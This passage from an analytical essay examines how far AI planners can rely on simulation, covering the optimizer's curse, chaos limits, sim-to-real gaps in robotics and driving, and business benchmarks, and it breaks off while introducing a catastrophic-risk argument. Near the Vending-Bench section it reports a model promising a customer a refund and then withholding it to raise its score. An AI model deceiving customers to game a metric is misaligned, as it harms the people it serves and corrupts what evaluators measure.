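Discounting the less reliable estimates can change which plan looks best. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are very inaccurate, and one is labeled 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins, while someone who discounts the unreliable labels takes the box with 50. It is hard to know how much to discount, because repeated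 rollouts can be used to estimate the sampling noise, but estimating the model error requires real results.

A planner can also subtract a penalty from the scores of plans about which the simulator is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses such a method, and accuracy on the school maths problems kept improving as the number of answers grew, instead of falling. The paper also criticises an earlier method for being so cautious that it rejected better answers merely because they were slightly unusual. A planner that always penalises unfamiliar plans will have trouble finding a really new one. The penalty also fails if the simulator is confident but wrong.

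Another option is to search less. Khalaf and colleagues tune either the number of candidates or how strongly the choice favours the highest score, but the tuning needs some examples with known true scores. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for such limits. In its model, a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed, imperfect score for outcomes does worse than one that acts at random, while an agent whose ability is limited to the right degree achieves good results. The model assumes that most possible outcomes are much worse than the present one, and that no one can supply enough information to make the score safe.

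More and better evidence can improve the choice itself. The table continues the worked example with 1,000 plans, in which the simulator's errors are as large as the differences between plans.

| What the planner does | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Takes the plan with the highest score | 2.3 |
| Halves every score first | 2.3, as expected |
| Averages two evaluators with independent errors of equal size | 2.6 |
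| Tries the top ten plans for real and keeps the best | 3.0 |
| Has a perfect simulator | 3.2 |

A second evaluator helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's. A second reward model trained on the same data, or a second judge with the same blind spots, may add little. Stricter checking has a drawback too, because checkers also reject good answers. In one of Iyengar's tests on software problems, an agent that made only one attempt at each problem solved 32.5% of them. When a language model screened the agent's work, success fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct solutions and there were no other attempts to use instead.

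Held-out tests, which play no part in the search, show how much of the winner's score was luck. They give the planner a more accurate estimate of the plan's performance, but they improve the choice only if the planner also tests some runners-up and is willing to switch to one of them. If a company tests hundreds of winners and keeps the one with the best held-out score, selection inflates that score too. Held-out rollouts from the same simulator also contain the same model error.

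Real trials avoid that problem. In the example, trying the top ten plans recovers about three-quarters of the value lost to the simulator's errors. Trials would also catch many of the rare bugs described earlier. With 1,000 plans, usually only one or two would trigger a bug, leaving most of the top ten to good plans. But with 10,000 plans, about ten would trigger a bug, and roughly half the time those plans would fill the entire top ten. For the company with 1,000 changes to its training program, ten real trials mean ten full training runs instead of one. Real trials are also impossible for a plan that can be carried out only once.

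Small samples of real results can also help a planner decide how to search. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small set of answers of known quality to set how many candidates to generate and how strictly to check them. On new problems, its best version came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in some setting. But the method needs known answers to similar problems, which are scarce when the plan is new.

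### When a mistake becomes part of the next planner

In a self-improvement loop, a wrongly accepted change becomes part of the system that proposes the next changes. Suppose one unit in the worked example is a 1% improvement to the model, and in each of ten rounds the company picks the change with the best simulated score out of 1,000. The predicted gain of 4.6% per round compounds to 57%, while the true gain of 2.3% per round compounds to about 25%.

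The model still improves, but losing half of the expected gain would cut a reproduction number (Burtsev's R) from 1.25 to about 0.63, so the loop would fade instead of accelerating.

An inflated score can also block later progress. Suppose the current version's recorded score is 3 points too high. A new version that is really 2 points better will then look 1 point worse, and a loop that keeps only the highest scorer will reject it. If the error was sampling noise, retesting the current version in every round would fix this, though it would take extra rollouts. If it was model error, the retest would probably give the same inflated score.

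When a loop trains a model on its own accepted answers, wrong answers that pass the checker also end up in the training data, as Stroebl and colleagues note. In the example with p = 10% and f = 5%, 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. Generating more answers enlarges the training set but doesn't change that share. The checker can't detect these mistakes, so a model that learns to repeat them will keep passing.

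Iyengar concludes that developers should remeasure the checker's errors whenever the model changes, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. When the checker was a reward model, resetting its pass mark for each new model removed the effect. A fixed test suite has no pass mark to reset, so someone has to write better tests. If the improved model writes them, its tests may miss the same mistakes it overlooked in its proposals, and the company would need outside evidence to notice.

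## How well can the real world be simulated?

In the worked example, searching 1,000 plans with a perfect simulator was nearly as good as searching a million with a flawed one. Isaac King, who had compared the physical world to chess, disagreed with Timothy B. Lee in late 2023 about how close to perfect a simulator of the real world could be.

In his full comment on Understanding AI, responding to an article Lee published in November, King noted that a chess player has about 35 possible moves on an average turn, so looking three moves ahead for each side involves almost two billion sequences. Programs play well by ignoring nearly all of them, and King thought a planner could do the same with the far larger number of possible actions in the real world. He also thought a planner could handle hidden information by assigning probabilities to an opponent's moves and choosing the action with the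 highest expected value.

King imagined training a huge neural network on physics data until it could predict the results of experiments, without simulating every particle. He thought it could then predict people too, "since humans run on physics". Another reader objected that AI can predict how one protein folds but not how proteins interact to build a cell, let alone how a person will behave. King granted in the same discussion that the rules of physics are "not super relevant to human matters", because human behaviour emerges many layers above them. This weakens his case, because the network would have to learn about people mostly from data about people.

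Lee answered in late December 2023, a date inferred from his mention of an article from the previous week. That article, Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers*, is about the crash data in Kusano's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), which appeared on 20 December.

Lee insisted on real data because every simulator leaves things out, and only real data can show which omissions are harmless. For example, sloshing fuel can push a rocket off course. Engineers who know this can add sloshing to their simulator, but they could also just design a better tank. The dangerous failures are those nobody has thought of, so they would be missing from the simulator too. People are even harder to simulate. Lee noted that Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with police officers directing traffic, though they have since done well overall.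 IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

A reader on King's side had already argued that records of past tests can replace new ones. Engineers don't build trial skyscrapers, yet even new designs stand up the first time. The reader added that an AI could be dangerous even if it needed some tests, as long as it needed few enough to outmanoeuvre people. But skyscrapers work the first time because engineers have long experience with steel and concrete, and a plan to outwit a government has far fewer close precedents.

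In what appears to be his reply to Lee's essay, King agreed that a superintelligence would need outside data, but thought he and Lee still disagreed about how far it could improve on human simulations. Chaos theory partly answers that question.

### Errors that double

The logistic map is a simple formula that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

If x starts at exactly 0.75, it stays there forever. The table shows what happens if it starts one millionth higher.

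| Step | Starting at 0.75 | Starting at 0.750001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.751 |
| 15 | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| 18 | 0.750 | 0.952 |
| 19 | 0.750 | 0.183 |

The error roughly doubles at each step, so it grows about a millionfold in 20 steps. An error of one in a million therefore fills the whole range after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting point a million times more accurately delays this by only about 20 more steps.

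Substituting x = sin²(πθ) shows why: each step doubles θ and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step discards the first digit after the point. Someone who knows only the first 20 binary digits of θ therefore knows none of the digits of its value after 20 steps.

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), who studied chaos for the research group AI Impacts, worked out a similar limit for pinball. He imagined a frictionless ball bouncing between three disks with a radius of 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. Because the disks are curved, two balls that hit at slightly different points leave at different angles and are at least five times as far apart by the next disk. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, so no one can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone, however intelligent, from aiming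 much more precisely than an atom's width.

This still leaves room to do better than people. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Predicting 12 would take a million times more precision.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events. If brains amplify small differences as pinball does, no AI could plan such a chain. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. But they say no one yet knows how much it affects the brain as a whole, since neurons behave chaotically only in some circumstances.

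### What AI has changed in weather forecasting

Weather is the classic chaotic system, and the traditional estimate is that detailed forecasts can't work beyond about two weeks. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about ten days, simulations did worse than a guess based on a location's past climate.

AI has made forecasts faster to compute and more accurate within that limit. In 2023, Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of reconstructed weather records. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip and beat the main physics-based forecast from Europe's leading weather centre on 90% of 1,380 measures. A later system, GenCast, estimates probabilities by generating many possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

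These networks support King's idea that AI can learn to predict a physical system without anyone programming in its laws. They also support Lee, because they needed decades of measurements, which physics-based simulations had helped turn into complete records.

Neural-network weather models haven't shown that the two-week limit on useful forecasts is wrong. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that one such model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so it made the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit in 2025 by adjusting GraphCast's starting conditions to produce useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. But they used the later weather to find those adjustments, which a forecaster can't do. The adjustments cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% but reduced a second model's error by at most 21%, so they were partly correcting GraphCast's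 own flaws.

### Missing facts

Lack of information can ruin a forecast even without chaos. Lee gives the example of an AI planning a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether Taiwan has secret weapons, how good morale is and whether American voters would support intervention. It couldn't deduce these facts from first principles, and China couldn't stage practice invasions to collect data.

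Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turns this into a general argument against an intelligence explosion. He describes prediction using Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

An agent gives a hypothesis H a prior probability P(H) before it sees the data D, and updates it to P(H|D) afterwards. It can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with a better prior or getting better data. Once its calculations are exact, they can't become more accurate, and hardware limits their speed. The agent has no intelligent way to improve its prior by itself, because the prior already contains whatever it believes before seeing any data. To get better data, it has to interact with the world.

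For example, suppose the planner thinks there is a 30% chance that Taiwan has a hidden missile battery, and everything it has seen is equally likely whether or not the battery exists. Bayes' rule then leaves the estimate at 30%, however fast or accurately the planner calculates. A new satellite image that is nine times as likely if the battery exists as if it doesn't would raise the estimate to 79%.

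Benthall's argument shows that an AI can't discover a fact by modifying itself if the available data have no bearing on that fact. But the argument doesn't establish his conclusion that fears of an intelligence explosion are misplaced. The limits on speed and accuracy matter little if today's systems are far below them, and a better learning method might extract a great deal from existing data.

### Computing power and other planners

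A perfect simulation would also need an impossible amount of computing power. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms, so storing one byte for each would fill 600 billion one-terabyte drives. Practical simulators therefore track larger units and average over the details. Heninger and Johnson point out that this fails when the details are chaotic. A simple model of a neuron won't work if the real neuron amplifies tiny differences in its proteins.

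Opponents can deliberately make themselves hard to predict. If a rival chooses between two routes by tossing a coin, no simulator can predict the route correctly more than half the time. People may also change their behaviour when they learn of a forecast. Suppose an app predicts that a share s of drivers will take a bridge, and the share that actually does is 0.9 − 0.5s because some drivers avoid the expected traffic. If the app predicts 90%, only 45% take the bridge, and the only prediction that comes true is 60%.

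The planner is part of the world too, and a computer can't exactly simulate itself faster than it runs. If it could simulate itself ten times as fast, it would get its own answer in a tenth of the time, the copy inside the simulation would get it in a hundredth, and so on without end. The planner therefore needs a simplified model of itself. This can work well, as when a chess program assumes that it will keep choosing good moves.

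Other advanced AIs are harder to simplify. To simulate a rival exactly before it acts, a planner needs the rival's code and more computing power than the rival uses. Recursive self-improvement makes this worse, because a planner looking several years ahead would have to predict the behaviour of AI systems more capable than itself.

### Planning without a long forecast

A planner may not need such detailed predictions. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful planning by people, who live among chaotic systems and still make plans that work. Chaos would prevent a superintelligence from planning much better than people only if people had already found most of the world's predictable patterns, and no one has shown that they have.

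Planners can also avoid the unpredictable parts. Heninger describes how professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board by catching it on a flipper and aiming for a ramp that returns it to them. In *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter argues that an AI asked for a plan would choose one that doesn't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another commenter accepts that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but thinks it is unreasonable to expect such a forecast.

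For the same reason, a planner might prefer a plan that works in many possible futures. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if a rival does what the simulator predicts and 0 otherwise, while another is worth 6 whatever the rival does. The first is better only if the prediction has more than a 60% chance of being right.

Correcting course can help even more. A controller could keep the logistic map near 0.75 by measuring x to within 0.001 at every step and pushing it back by the measured error. Each push would leave an error of at most 0.001, which would grow to only about 0.002 before the next push. This would keep x predictable indefinitely, even though each measurement is a thousand times less accurate than the one whose forecast failed after about 20 steps.

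Feedback helps with longer plans in the same way. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 35% chance. If the planner can notice when a step fails and retry it once, with the same chance of success, the whole plan's chance rises to 90%. This requires the planner to see the failure in time and be able to recover from it, which may be impossible if the failed step alerts an opponent.

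Many plans also depend only on averages. From almost any starting point, the logistic map has a long-run average of 0.5 and spends about a fifth of its time above 0.9, even though no one can predict its value at step 1,000 from an ordinary measurement of its start. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably, so averages can't always be predicted.

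### Simulated people

Language models have so far predicted groups of people better than individuals. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and was just as strong for unpublished studies, which the model could not have read about. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects. It could therefore help someone choose the more persuasive of two messages but mislead them about whether either was worth sending.

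Accurate averages can also hide serious errors. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's simulated respondents matched average political attitudes in a real survey fairly well. But their answers varied too little, and the relationships between their attitudes and personal characteristics were often wrong. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later.

The evidence on simulating individuals is mixed. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, the model would get 68% right. In a larger set of tests by Peng, Toubia and colleagues in 2025, "digital twins" had detailed information about each person, but their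 answers correlated with the real people's answers at only about 0.2 on average.

These experiments used older models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that a planner would find it easier to predict how a large population will respond to an advertisement than how one official will respond to a threat.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test whether AI can predict events whose outcomes no one knows yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025, the best language model's score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.101. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records,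 scored 0.081.

The institute extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In another contest, run by the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2025, a system from the company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these results probably understate what AI can do in 2026.

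Nobody knows how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters. Even an ideal forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) on events that have a 30% chance of happening given everything anyone could find out. If the ideal score on ForecastBench were 0.07, superforecasters would already be close to the limit, but if it were 0.03, AI could still become much better than they are.

Tournaments also test predictions of what will happen, while a planner needs to know what would happen if it acted. A tournament can score forecasts of a plan's result once someone carries it out, but it can't score forecasts for plans that no one tries. A model could therefore be excellent at predicting elections but poor at ranking its own plans for influencing one.

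## Do gains made in simulation carry over to the real world?

When engineers train or choose something in simulation and then try it on real equipment, it usually performs worse. They call this loss the sim-to-real gap. An equal loss for every option wouldn't change their ranking, so the gap harms plan search mainly when some options lose much more than others.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

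In 2019, OpenAI trained a neural network to solve a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). Ordinary software decided which faces to turn, and the network only had to learn how to move the fingers. It practised entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

Simulated physics never quite matches a real hand, so OpenAI kept varying it, a method called domain randomization. In one practice session the cube might be slippery, and in the next the motors might respond late. A network that can handle all these variations has a good chance of handling the real hand too. Engineers had previously decided how far to vary each quantity. A new program instead started with no variation, tested the network at the edges of each range, and widened a range whenever the network did well there. The network also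 had a memory, which let it adjust to an unfamiliar hand during a trial.

OpenAI tested the method on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

| Who or what set the variation | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
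| Engineers | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| The program, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| The program, with far more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

In simulation the first network did slightly better than the second, but on the robot it did only a fifth as well. A separate network, which located the cube in camera images, failed even more badly without randomization. Its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

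The Rubik's Cube was harder than the block. The best network completed a full scramble, 43 turns and flips, in two of ten trials, and half a scramble in six. These results required a special cube with sensors inside. With cameras alone, the network completed half a scramble twice and never a full one. With only ten trials, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

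If all 43 movements were equally reliable, a 20% chance of completing them would mean that each one worked about 96% of the time. At 99%, the chance of a full solve would be 65%. So a small error in the simulator can ruin a long plan if one failed step ends the plan.

Akkaya and colleagues also retested a network from OpenAI's earlier work with the block. It had averaged 18.8 successes on the robot but now averaged 4.0, presumably because engineers had since changed the hardware and the simulator. None of the networks had trained on the real hand, but the engineers had recorded the hand's movements to calibrate the simulator, and they needed the robot to find out which networks worked.

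### Robots in 2025 and 2026

*MolmoB0T* (2026) is the best recent evidence that robots can learn real-world skills from simulation alone. Many robotics researchers have thought that they need at least some real practice. The paper describes MolmoBot, a controller for a robot arm that learned from a collection of 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real ones. In 120 real trials of picking up and placing objects, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time. π0.5, a leading open model whose developers used more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

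Those two models differ in design as well as in data, so the researchers also trained a model with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, using only simulated demonstrations. It clearly beat the original π0, which is fairly convincing evidence that the simulated data helped. Picking and placing is a forgiving task, though, because a robot that misses can often try again. When a MolmoBot controller had to pull open real doors, it gripped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interfered.

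Other results vary a lot. *UniBYD* (2025) reports a 62% success rate on a real robot hand, compared with rates above 95% in simulation. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five controllers succeeded in 25% of real trials. The humanoid robot in *FetchMan* (2026), which walks to an object and grasps it, succeeded in 73.3% of real trials without any real-world training data.

For plan search, comparing versions of the same system is more useful. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor, the instrument that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The robot grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of 50 real ones. Without a step that picks out the instrument in the camera image, it succeeded in 88% of simulated trials but only 22% of real ones. Across eight versions of the system, success ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% in real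 trials. The version that scored 96% in simulation did no better on the real robot than the one that scored 94%.

*FetchMan* reports a similar result. When the researchers swapped the part of the network that processes images, success fell from 67% to 42% in simulation, and to zero on the real robot.

The method that does better in simulation sometimes does worse in the real world. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a robot trained with plain randomization scored 88.5% at stacking objects in simulation, compared with 85.3% for one trained with automatic randomization. On real hardware it scored 58.3%, compared with 65.1%. The researchers' own method, which uses an AI model to help tune the randomization, came first in both. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared humanoid controllers trained on 100 simulated or 100 real demonstrations. The controller trained on simulated demonstrations did better in the simulator,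 by 39% to 31%, but worse in reality, by 35% to 40%. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a planner choosing among many good options has to judge differences of about this size.

A simulator can also make a good option look useless. *X2Real* (2026) tested a controller trained only on real data. Its simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, but adding three precision tasks lowered this to 0.74. In one of those, placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the controller succeeded in 70% of real attempts but in none of the simulated ones, so a search that relied on this simulator would have rejected it.

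### Waymo's simulated miles

Lee used Waymo to illustrate the value and limits of simulation. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation by 2021. The real miles supplied the data for checking and improving the simulator. Lee didn't think this practice had made the software superhuman, and noted that Waymo's driverless service didn't yet use freeways.

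That description is out of date. Waymo has started driverless freeway rides (Jacobs, *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*). In September 2026 it reached its 14th city, by Compton's count (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It expanded again in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

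The crash record is also much stronger now. Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury than average human drivers would have had, or roughly three instead of 58. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so these figures are weak evidence of how safe Waymo is there. The independent study by IIHS covers only about 50 million miles, from 2021 to 2024, and its results are less favorable. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo crashed 4% more often than people did. Even so, both sources suggest that Waymo now crashes considerably less than the average driver.

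Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of this is due to simulation, because there is no public comparison between its software and a version that never practised in simulation. Waymo (2026) built its latest simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a huge collection of videos and generates interactive 3D scenes. The simulator produces camera images and the matching laser measurements, and engineers can ask for a tornado, an elephant, or a replay in which the car drove differently. Waymo mentions billions of virtual miles but gives no measure of how they affected real driving.

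One scene in that February 2026 announcement is a flooded suburban street. In April an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into standing water, which swept it into a creek, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because its software could slow down for water on faster roads and then drive into it anyway. Waymo hasn't said whether it had practised for floods like this one, but a company that can simulate floods can still miss the kind that causes trouble. Waymo's cars also made new mistakes on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes another recall, which followed several cases of cars passing signs that closed a ramp.

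Some failures involve people, such as remote staff, whom a driving simulation may leave out. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals, and drove past after the assistant wrongly said no, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). SFist reports that during a power cut in San Francisco, so many cars asked for help at dark traffic lights that the staff couldn't keep up, and cars stalled in the road. A simulation of one car at a dark light could have missed this problem.

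Waymo changed its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses. A year later, federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the change had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix may still have helped, since Waymo now has far more cars on the road.

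### Fusion, materials and drugs

A tokamak is a fusion device that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In 2022, Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL trained a neural network to control a simulated tokamak, then ran it directly on the real device. The network adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second to hold the plasma in several shapes, and it also held two separate plasmas at once.

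They had varied the uncertain quantities during training, as OpenAI did with its robot hand. They also trained the network to avoid states that decades of plasma physics had shown the simulator modeled badly. In 2024, Seo and colleagues relied more directly on real data at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. They trained a model on records of earlier experiments to predict a dangerous instability, then trained a controller to avoid it.

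Searching for new materials is closer to searching for the best plan, because a computer scores a vast number of candidates and people try to make a few of the best. In 2023, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and they classed about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Cheetham and Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. A low calculated energy suggests that a crystal could exist, but not that anyone knows how to make it or has a use for it.

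The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make such predicted materials without human help. Szymanski and colleagues initially reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are less neatly arranged than predicted. The A-Lab's scientists answered that their main aim had been to show what an automated laboratory could do.

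The A-Lab made real powders, but its software had to identify them from X-ray measurements, and those identifications were also disputed. So even a real experiment needs a reliable evaluator, and a planner that learned from the original count would have learned partly from mistakes.

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted how drug candidates discovered with AI had done in clinical trials. Of the 24 that had completed phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with a historical rate of roughly 40 to 65%. Of the ten that had completed phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four succeeded, which is about the usual rate. AI may be better at designing molecules that pass safety trials than at predicting which ones will treat a disease, but ten phase II results are too few to establish that. The count also depends on what qualifies as "discovered with AI",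 since most drug companies use some software.

A more encouraging result came in 2025 from a trial of the lung drug rentosertib. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose both the drug's biological target and its molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 ml of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. The trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups.

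### A simulated shop and a real one

One unusually direct comparison comes from business. Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from Andon Labs, gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices, and a formula determines how many customers buy. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished with an average of $1,568 over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But the model was erratic, and its worst run ended with $276.

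Around the same time, Anthropic and Andon Labs put the same model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model found unusual products and handled many requests, but over about a month the business's value fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800. Staff talked the model into discounts. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that it could have bought for $15.

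The two tests used different tools and products, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The most obvious difference, though, was that the simulated customers followed a formula based on prices, weather and the season, while the real ones also argued, joked and looked for weaknesses. A model could therefore do very well in the simulation without learning to refuse customers' requests.

The shop did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. With newer models and better tools for tracking costs, it rarely had a week with a loss. But when journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in their newsroom, it ended with a loss of more than $1,000 after they persuaded it to give things away, including a PlayStation 5. The improvements had come from running a real shop, but they didn't prepare the model for new people who were trying to beat it.

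Simulated profit can also reward the wrong behaviour. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 on a later version of the benchmark. In one run it promised a customer a refund but decided not to send it. This raised the score, but a real shop that cheated its customers might lose them or end up in court.

### Language models that plan with their own predictions

A web agent must choose what to click at each step, and some clicks, such as placing an order, are hard to undo. In 2024, Gu and colleagues built WebDreamer, in which a language model describes what each possible click would probably lead to, scores the imagined results and takes the best option. On a benchmark of test websites, this raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6%. An agent that actually visited the pages and backtracked reached 26.2%. Simulation therefore provided most of the benefit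 of real exploration, in a setting where most pages follow familiar conventions.

In other experiments, planning of this kind gave little or no gain. Ziru Chen and colleagues tested language models on database queries and maths problems in 2024. More elaborate search clearly beat writing several answers and keeping the top-rated one, but only when the judge rating the answers was right at least 90% of the time. The language models they tested were less accurate than that, and with them as judges, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long and gained almost nothing.

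A model's judgement can even make results worse. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati had GPT-4 colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It solved 16% of the problems in one attempt, but only about 2% when it criticised and revised its own answers, because it often rejected correct solutions. When a simple program checked the answers instead, GPT-4 solved more than twice as many problems as it had in one attempt. GPT-4 is old, and newer models are much better judges, but the result is still a reason not to let one model propose the plans, predict their outcomes and score them.

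### Plans that nobody has compared

No controlled comparison seems to exist for long-range strategy in business, politics or war. One would be feasible in business, where a chain with 200 shops could choose 100 at random, run them for a year on the plan that did best in simulation, and let experienced managers run the rest. Elections and wars are too few and too different from one another for this, and nobody can rerun them with another plan.

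War games can't show which choices would work in a real crisis, because they are simulations too. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared their choices with those of language models in the same simulation. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed in important details.

The successes in other fields may not carry over to strategy. The fusion controller, the robots and probably much of Waymo's software used simulation for practice. They keep measuring what happens and correcting themselves, the fusion controller within a fraction of a millisecond, so none of them had to find one plan in advance and follow it to the end. A government that chose the wrong opening move in a trade war might not find out for months.

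The successful simulators also got the important details right, which is different from being realistic in general. For the surgical robot, one step in the image processing mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. They discovered this by testing on the real robot, where a failed grasp did little harm. Google could likewise check the simulated gain from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule after deploying it in data centres, and undo the change if the gain wasn't real.

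Waymo shows that a system can work among people who react to it. But drivers mostly follow familiar rules and rarely try to defeat the car, and Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles of evidence about what they do. The journalists in the newsroom shop were trying to defeat the model, as a rival company or an enemy army would. Records of an opponent's past behaviour would also be less useful, since the opponent could change tactics.

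| Domain | What the simulation covered | What people wanted to improve | What happened in the world | Real data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand (2019) | Hand, cube and cameras | Finger movements | Two full solves in ten trials, with a sensor-equipped cube | Measurements to calibrate the simulator |
| Robot arm (MolmoBot, 2026) | Rooms and objects | Picking and placing | 79.2% success | No robot data, but ordinary images and text |
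| Driving (Waymo) | Roads, traffic and sensors | Safe driving | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study; simulation's share unknown | Many millions of miles |
| Fusion control (2022) | Plasma and magnetic coils | Control of the plasma's shape | Held several shapes on a real device | Decades of earlier plasma research |
| Materials (A-Lab, 2023) | Energies of crystals | Stable new compounds | 41 of 58 by the first count, none new according to critics | Known crystals, then laboratory tests |
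| Drugs (to 2023) | Varied by company | Effective molecules | 21 of 24 passed phase I, 4 of 10 passed phase II | Laboratory data and trials on patients |
| Small shop (2025) | Suppliers and average demand | Profit | A loss in the first trial, better results later | Months of real trading |
| Web agents (2024) | The page after each click | Tasks completed | Success rose from 17.6% to 23.6% on test websites | The language model's general training data |
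| Strategy in business, politics or war | Markets, voters or opponents | Winning | No controlled comparison | Scarce, and opponents can make it obsolete |

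## What do the two arguments imply about catastrophic risk?

An AI that improved itself quickly and planned well would cause a catastrophe only if several other things also went wrong. The threat that people infer from the two arguments is a chain of five claims:

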